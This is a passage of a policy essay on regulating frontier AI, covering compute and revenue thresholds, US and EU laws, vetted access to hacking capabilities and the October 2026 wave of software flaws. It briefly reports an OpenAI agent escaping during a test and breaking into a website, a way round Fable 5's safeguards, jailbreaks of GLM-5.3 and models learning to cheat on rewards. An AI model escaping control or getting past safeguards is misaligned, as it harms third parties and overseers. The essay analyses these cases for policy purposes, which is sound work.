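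The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) takes the opposite view. He considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people apply AI within one country, and notes that governments already do so. He thinks regulating development at the global frontier is much harder, partly because governments cannot easily verify that developers are complying. He is probably right that regulating use is easier. But rules on use mainly influence people and companies that intend to obey the law, such as a bank deciding whom to lend to. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, so a law against doing it with AI would add little.

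### Developers too small to count

The main objection to developer-based rules is that they don't cover small or new developers. The findings of a frontier AI bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

If the aim is competence, this exemption covers the wrong companies. The largest companies can afford the best engineers and already have teams that look for faults. A start-up that has never trained a large model is more likely to make a basic mistake, but has fewer duties or none.

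One argument for the exemption is that the biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous capability first, so watching them gives everyone else some warning. This is a good argument where a few months are enough to prepare a defence, but a poor one for specialised biology models, which a small group might build first.

Revenue thresholds exempt some large developers. A company can spend $2 billion on research before it sells anything, and one that gives away its model's weights may earn little even if millions of people use the model.

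Rules based on training compute hardly apply to downstream developers, who modify existing models. California's law counts people as frontier developers only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to exceed the law's threshold. Someone who downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it on a few chips does not qualify. European Commission guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars, far below that threshold.

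### How existing laws mix the designs

LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that industry and government mostly agree that the most advanced AI systems should have a separate legal category. They agree less on what to call it or which systems are advanced enough to qualify.

The European Union's AI Act attaches rules to uses, models and developers. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates others as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. It also has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in the category, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its test results and number of users.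 Developers of models in this category must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets duties according to the compute used to train a model and the revenue of its developer. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid these extra duties by splitting itself up.

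New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by how much it had spent on compute. After amendments that the governor negotiated, it closely resembles California's law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP, which the developer can contest | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
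| Usual time limit for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start of the duties on frontier models | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. All three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, the lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

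### Do these laws require competent staff?

Neither California nor New York tests the skill of the people who train or assess a model. California protects safety employees who report a serious danger, but sets no standard for how good they must be at finding one. The original text of New York's Senate bill required a developer to describe in detail how its tests would show whether a model could escape control, or whether someone could modify it or use it to create another frontier model. Writing such a description takes some skill, but a developer could also hire a consultant or ask an AI model to do it.

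The EU comes closer to requiring competence. Under its AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act has no equivalent rule for the engineers who train general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, does ask for qualified evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question.

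In the United States, the proposal closest to a competence test comes from Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which would require every AI company to have a public charter, a technical safety specialist on its board and an independent chief safety officer. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was safe and complied with the rules. This would give someone with relevant knowledge the authority that OpenAI's testers who had doubts in 2025 lacked. But the framework does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear whether a two-person start-up would also need a safety specialist. Charters would also last ten years, although companies change their methods much more often than that.

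A law could judge a company's results instead of its staff. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes federal rules on frontier development. Before the newest bills in Congress appeared, the group complained that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. In California, a company that publishes a weak safety framework and follows it has largely done what the law requires.

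### How a compute threshold erodes

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to two advantages: compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that governments can see who is planning one and roughly predict how capable the model will be.

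A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations today will take C/g^t after t years. The requirement therefore falls tenfold in log 10 / log g years. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year, that is 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, which is California's threshold, would need only 10^25 in early 2028. If progress were threefold a year, the tenfold fall would take about 25 months.

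The 10^26 FLOP line is already old, since it comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states then adopted the same number. If the compute needed to build a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 needs about 4 × 10^23 now. If it falls only threefold a year, the model needs about 3 × 10^24. Both figures are well below the EU's line. Small developers may not benefit from every new method, so some of them will need more compute than these figures.

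The compute threshold has become less reliable at identifying frontier models. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models. Some of these advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and many used far less compute than the threshold, according to IT之家. Outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so a regulator could not have relied on them to identify which models crossed the threshold.

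Most of the year's Claude models, taken individually, were therefore not frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and earns enough revenue, so it must still have a safety framework. The developer-based part of the law thus makes up for some of the weakness in the model-based part. A rival that learned to build equally capable models without ever crossing that threshold would escape both parts, whatever its revenue.

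At the same time, more companies will be able to train models above the threshold. On the kind of chip most developers used in 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $200 million at $3 an hour. If chips keep doubling in price performance every two years, the same run will cost under $40 million in five years. A fixed threshold will then cover more companies every year and miss more of the models that originally worried lawmakers.

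### Lowering the line

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

To keep covering the capabilities that take 10^26 FLOP today, California would have to lower its threshold to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in five years. A training run of that size costs about $27,000 at current prices. The state would then have to supervise university groups, start-ups and some hobbyists, most of whom would be building models that people by then considered ordinary. The compliance cost per developer would also matter much more, because a safety framework that takes two employees a year to write is a trivial expense for Google but could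 put a five-person company out of business.

Start-up investors are already resisting a much smaller change. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A training run of 10^25 FLOP still costs about $20 million, which few start-ups spend on a single model, but the price is falling, so more of them could reach the threshold.

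### Testing capabilities instead

Rules could instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as writing working exploits without help. This would tie the rules most closely to the danger, and it would cover both an efficient model from a small developer and an expensive one. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

METR's small team needed 11 weeks to examine how fast Anthropic was speeding up its research. If a proper assessment of one developer takes that long, a team can do four or five a year. One team could roughly keep up with five developers, but assessing five hundred each year would take more than a hundred teams, and AI companies are also paying to hire people with the necessary skills. Automated tests are cheaper, but a determined developer can prepare a model to pass them.

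The tests may not be good enough anyway. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

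OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a cheaper measurement. Companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but considers loss inadequate by itself, because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, before o3, which was more capable despite its higher loss. Such a limit might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

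Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. These measures are sensible for a handful of large companies but would be unworkable for thousands of small ones, since few could find an auditor.

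### Following the money

A threshold based on a company's spending keeps the number of regulated parties small. Regulators don't need to lower it when methods improve, because the companies at the frontier generally spend what they save on more ambitious models. The drawback is that regulators stop watching a capability once small companies can afford to build it.

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, shows how such a test could work. Its duties increase with the developer's size, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. A developer is "large" if it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI-related development, and "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion.

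Companies have a reason to describe regulated spending as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, faced the same problem in defining which uses of compute make AI more capable. Counting all compute is the simplest definition that companies cannot evade, but it gives them no reason to move compute into safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some safety and product work, and count doubtful cases as capability work.

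The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Lori Trahan, counts nearly everything as development spending, including security and evaluation as well as training. A developer cannot lower its total by calling its engineers safety researchers, but spending an extra $100 million on testing moves it closer to the next tier. The incentive to spend less on safety is probably harmless at these amounts, since no company would skimp on security just to stay under $1 billion. It would matter more if lawmakers lowered the threshold to reach small companies.

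Revenue tests can also miss new models because they measure past revenue. The kill switch bill covers a system only if its training cost over $100 million in computing. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the bill would exempt any new model in its first months on the market, when people know least about it.

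### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

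| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mainly triggers the duties | The developer's size | The release of an advanced model | The use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
| Who does the checking | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the model must pass | No binding federal safety standard | Approval before release | Government safety standards |

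The FRONTIER Act is the most developer-based of the three, though it starts with a model-based test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July version covers only developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP. A company that trained models efficiently could stay below that threshold and avoid every tier, however much it spent. The act considers danger at a later stage. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in force, but she had not released its full text by the end of that month.

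The MONITOR Act applies mainly to models and in effect requires a licence for each advanced one. Hashim and colleagues consider it a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. ARI reports that the administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, so a statute would at least give developers a written rule. But approval before release would come too late to prevent the danger that OpenAI's agent posed to Hugging Face, because the agent escaped during a test of an unreleased model.

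The SAFE AI Act is the best suited of the three to an accident of that kind, because it would have government evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally. It is also the only one that Hashim and colleagues describe as creating duties based on harm. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so the company whose agent broke into a website would have to compensate the owner. With liability, nobody has to guess in advance which models are dangerous, but it is a weak deterrent for a start-up with few assets. It also seems to fit a model that acts on its own better than one that does what a criminal asks.

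The draft goes further than the other two in controlling the pace of development. The regulator could require companies to set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In practice, it could forbid fully automated AI research. This power would be easiest to use on a few companies with enormous computing clusters, and its enforcers would need to understand AI research nearly as well as the researchers do.

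Congress may not pass any of the three. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects Democrats to have a new opportunity when they take control of Congress in January, perhaps with help from some sceptical Republicans, but President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about fifteenfold in 18 months. A law written with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the same delay would therefore need a threshold of about 7 × 10^24 on the day it took effect to cover the same capabilities.

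## Can dangerous capabilities be limited to qualified users, and for how long?

Laws on developers and models mostly do not specify who may use a dangerous capability once a company has built it. So far, companies have usually decided this themselves through staged access, which means giving a capability first to vetted users and only later, if ever, to everyone. They have tried it mainly with hacking capabilities, because people who repair software need much the same skill as people who break into it.

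### How a company vets its users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets security professionals use Claude for work it would otherwise refuse. Applicants first prove their identity with a passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

Applicants then describe their work, and those who want to carry out test attacks must prove that this is their job. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, a recent report or client reference, and two testers with certificates in offensive security, which usually require passing an exam. AI therefore already has something close to a competence test, but for users rather than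 developers.

Applicants' security matters too, because a thief who took over a vetted account would gain its permissions. Members must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Members at the two higher levels also need background checks and devices that their organisation controls.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
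| Permitted work | Studying malware, confirming flaws, responding to break-ins | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, as the US government helps with each review |

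At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. By default, it keeps members' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its discretion.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how access levels change what users can do. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw to check that a repair works. GPT-5.5 refuses ordinary users but gives verified defenders the exploit. The user then asks to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses even verified defenders. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, goes ahead. The request doesn't prove that the user owns the website, so OpenAI has to rely on its earlier checks and on monitoring.

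### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

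Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

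Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. People checked 1,752 of those, with six independent security firms doing almost all of the checking. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, and 62% were both real and serious. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had patched 75, taking two weeks on average for each. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's public dashboard from the day before, which listed 1,596 flaws of every severity reported to 281 projects, with 97 patched. Many of the reports were recent, and projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the volunteers who maintain open-source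 software were also overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

By convention, researchers wait 90 days before they describe a new flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. Anthropic therefore began by publishing only totals and a few examples, such as a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The lack of detail makes the results hard for outsiders to check, although Mozilla's fixes provide some independent support.

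In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than three months later.

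Anthropic also found ways to give part of the capability to the public. Claude Fable 5, released in June, made the model widely available with safeguards that blocked hacking work. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could use Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model instructions, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This is a sensible compromise because most organisations want their software repaired and have no need to attack anything.

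### Who counted as qualified?

Glasswing chose organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is open to anyone who can pass its checks. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company did not think it practical or appropriate for anyone to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria that it could increasingly automate.

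The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was not convinced the difference was so great. Users could verify themselves with a photo of their ID, but he pointed out that OpenAI's best security tools still required a separate application. By October the two companies had become more alike, because individuals with an ordinary paid plan could apply for Anthropic's lowest level of access.

Many legitimate defenders still lacked access. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number. All 11 launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Freelance testers, however skilled, cannot get the access Anthropic gives testing firms, and a new firm has to wait a year or find other proof.

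The checks establish identity and experience better than intent. A certified tester with a clean record could still sell exploits on the side. But identity checks deter people who have something to lose, and they would have stopped the low-skilled man who breached 14 companies from getting an official exemption for his work.

### The US government suspends access

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. In response, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

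According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials how to get past Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

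Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it had some reason to complain. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, companies could hardly release any, since every known safeguard has such weaknesses. However, only ten days before the suspension, Anthropic had said that it knew of no developer, including itself, that had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. By 12 June Fable 5 was public, so officials were understandably nervous.

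On 26 June, the commerce secretary allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100, all of them American. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with officials on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

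The suspension took effect immediately because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. It lasted 18 days and also took the models away from defenders who were using them. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is competent or well-meaning. Foreign hospitals and banks now know that the US government can cut off their best security tools overnight.

### Why vetting ends when the weights are public

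None of these controls works on a model that people can download. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, address this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They explain that ordinary safety plans assume the developer can choose its users, watch what they do and withdraw a bad release, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

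Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models need a larger margin of safety. If a closed model shows some ability to help with an attack, vetting and monitoring can reduce the risk. The same ability in an open-weight model is more likely to lead to harm, so extra precautions should begin at a lower level of ability. They would also consider who might misuse the model, where people will run it, and how well society could cope.

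Z.ai tried a form of staged access with GLM-5.3. It first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, depending on the technique, and an attacker with the weights can simply remove the safeguards.

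### What a developer can do before release

A developer cannot correct a mistake later, so it has to take most of its precautions beforehand. It can filter the most dangerous material out of the training data, which makes some sense for biology but is much less promising for hacking. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview is good at security because it is good at understanding and changing complex software, so removing that skill would ruin it as a programming tool.

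Another precaution is to test the model against particular kinds of attacker. Developers often report that a model would or would not help "a malicious actor" without saying who that is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. This would also prevent a developer from deciding after a worrying result that the attacker was unrealistic.

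An experiment by Epoch AI shows how much the attacker's budget can matter. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what the repairs fixed and built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it. This worked on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October and took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). A similar attack on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

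A test that allowed the attacker $50 might have missed the danger to Firefox. Even a generous test can't prove that a model is safe, because a richer or more patient attacker might succeed where the testers failed. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can at least watch how people use Opus, but a developer that publishes a model's weights must decide under the same uncertainty and can't take the weights back.

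Finally, a developer can delay the release while others repair the flaws the model finds. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks each to patch, and people then have to install the patches. A delay of several months would be more useful, but the developer would lose customers if a rival released first.

### Buying time to adapt

Restrictions can delay the spread of a capability, but they become harder to maintain as more developers acquire it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 29 organisations that had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 within about four years of its release. They think it would be impractical and undesirable for governments to supervise ever-smaller developers, citing a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues on governing AI through computing power.

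In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer." On this view, restricting access is meant to give people time to prepare, and it achieves little if nobody uses that time.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the preparations into avoidance, defence and remedy. They imagine a criminal who uses AI to write convincing, personalised emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret designs and sell them to a foreign government.

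Avoidance makes the criminal less able or less likely to try. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, and the police can make punishment more likely. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails, install software that warns them, and let only a few people open the designs, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage after a theft. The company can keep false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot tell which to trust. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign buyer, who would need their tacit knowledge to use the documents.

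These measures work whichever model the criminal uses, including a downloaded one with no safeguards. But millions of organisations have to take them, whereas restricting access needs the cooperation of only a few AI companies. Glasswing combined the two approaches by restricting a model to give people time to repair software.

### When more time would not help enough

The argument for adaptation assumes that people can build a defence in the time available, which is harder against a new virus than against a software flaw. Vaccines take time to develop and manufacture, and a fast-spreading disease could kill many people before these are ready.

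There is a good case for restricting a capability indefinitely where attackers have a lasting advantage. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that making it public would add 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophic epidemic. Restricting it for ten years would avoid a risk of about 5%, even if the restriction eventually failed and nobody had prepared in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to any harm that continues for as long as the capability is available. Vetting is also feasible, because few people need the most dangerous biological knowledge for their work. Anthropic handles biology in a separate programme, and approval for security work does not relax its biology safeguards.

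Some people think attackers have the advantage in software too. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders must guard every route. Defenders also can't yet fully trust AI tools in their most important systems, where a mistake could shut down a power station. An early survey of experts suggested AI would favour attackers at least in the short term. Anthropic is more hopeful about the long term, because developers can use the same models to find flaws before they release a program.

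Permanent restriction depends on the cooperation of every capable developer in every country, and it gives a few companies and governments lasting power over everyone else. It may still be justified for the knowledge needed to cause an epidemic, but it is much harder to justify for the ability to find software flaws, because almost every organisation has software to defend.

### The flaws disclosed in October 2026

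In the autumn of 2026, a wave of software flaws tested how well defenders had used their time. On 13 October, Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws at once, more than in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes this to Microsoft's use of AI to find flaws. Over the next ten days, several much more alarming problems became public, and security workers began to call the month "Black October".

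The worst was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites reportedly use. The flaws let an attacker take control of a web server from anywhere. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but could not make one work. Sundararajan recounts in *Black October* that two groups of defenders found the flaws with AI. They were Calif, a firm that used OpenAI's models as part of OpenAI's "Patch the Planet" programme, and Wiz, Google's security company, which used in-house models.

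The repair went badly. The PHP Foundation gave website owners 18 hours' notice of a patch on 21 October, so they could install it as soon as it was released. The details leaked within hours. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* attributes the leak to the accidental release of a video that demonstrated the flaw, after which a security company published its own fix six hours early. Governments advised organisations to disconnect affected systems, and several European government websites went offline. Volunteers did much of the work on the patch, which did not cover older versions of PHP.

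Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), from another security company, describes what attackers had done by early November:

| Problem | Patched or blocked | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Many attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
| A flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software | 21 October | Some, with few public details |
| Four flaws in Plex, a media server | Early August | Attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency |
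| A flaw in GitLab, a tool for software developers, with the maximum severity score | 21 October | None reported |
| Eight weak encryption keys from the Indian company eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |

Palo Alto Networks made the 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The company was one of Glasswing's launch partners and had released over five times as many patches as usual that spring. Its firewalls were still vulnerable because their management pages run on PHP, which other people maintain. Giving large companies the best model therefore does not protect even them unless someone also repairs the free software they depend on.

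The damage was nevertheless smaller than many people had feared. Wiz saw no PHP2Shell attack succeed from start to finish on the systems it monitors. An exploit built for one server rarely works on another unless someone adapts it. Hacktron found that frontier models could do this in hours, while the open-weight models it tried could not. In this case, the restrictions on closed models probably made attacks harder, although Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

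### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, wrote a few weeks before Black October that the warnings about Mythos had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April.

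In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense, but he still expected people to muddle through. He added that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, would still have to get people to visit the web page containing it.

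Lambert is right that the predictions of immediate disaster have not come true. However, the lack of a disaster in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened if attackers had had Mythos in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos for over four months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws that were still open in April. Evidence of attacks also arrives late, because victims often discover a break-in months after it happens.

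### Did defenders use the months they had?

Large software companies clearly released many more security fixes in 2026. From January to October, Google released 3,686 for Chrome on computers, compared with 270 in all of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Oracle released 3,561, compared with 1,379 the year before. The number of flaws that the US cybersecurity agency confirmed hackers had used rose much less, from 245 in 2025 to 283 so far in 2026. The full-year increase will be larger, but the rise so far is small compared with the growth in known flaws, from about 45,000 to more than 84,000.

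Volunteer projects had less help. In April, Anthropic offered $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits for partners to use its model. On 21 August, about a week before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, it announced another $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. More money in April would probably have done more good, because there were too few people to check and repair all the flaws AI was already finding.

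The head start for this capability lasted less than five months, though Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking overall. Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted stronger models in the same way. Each new model can give defenders another few months with tools that attackers lack, if the companies keep their lead and nobody steals the weights.

Users were the slowest to adapt. Plex had patched its flaws in early August, yet attackers were still exploiting them in October on servers whose owners had not installed the update. Even professionals struggled with the workload. In one survey, 22% of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly batch of patches. In India, about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktop computers in September came from Windows 10. Owners of those computers now get security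 fixes only if they sign up for them, which costs nearly 6,000 rupees for the first year.
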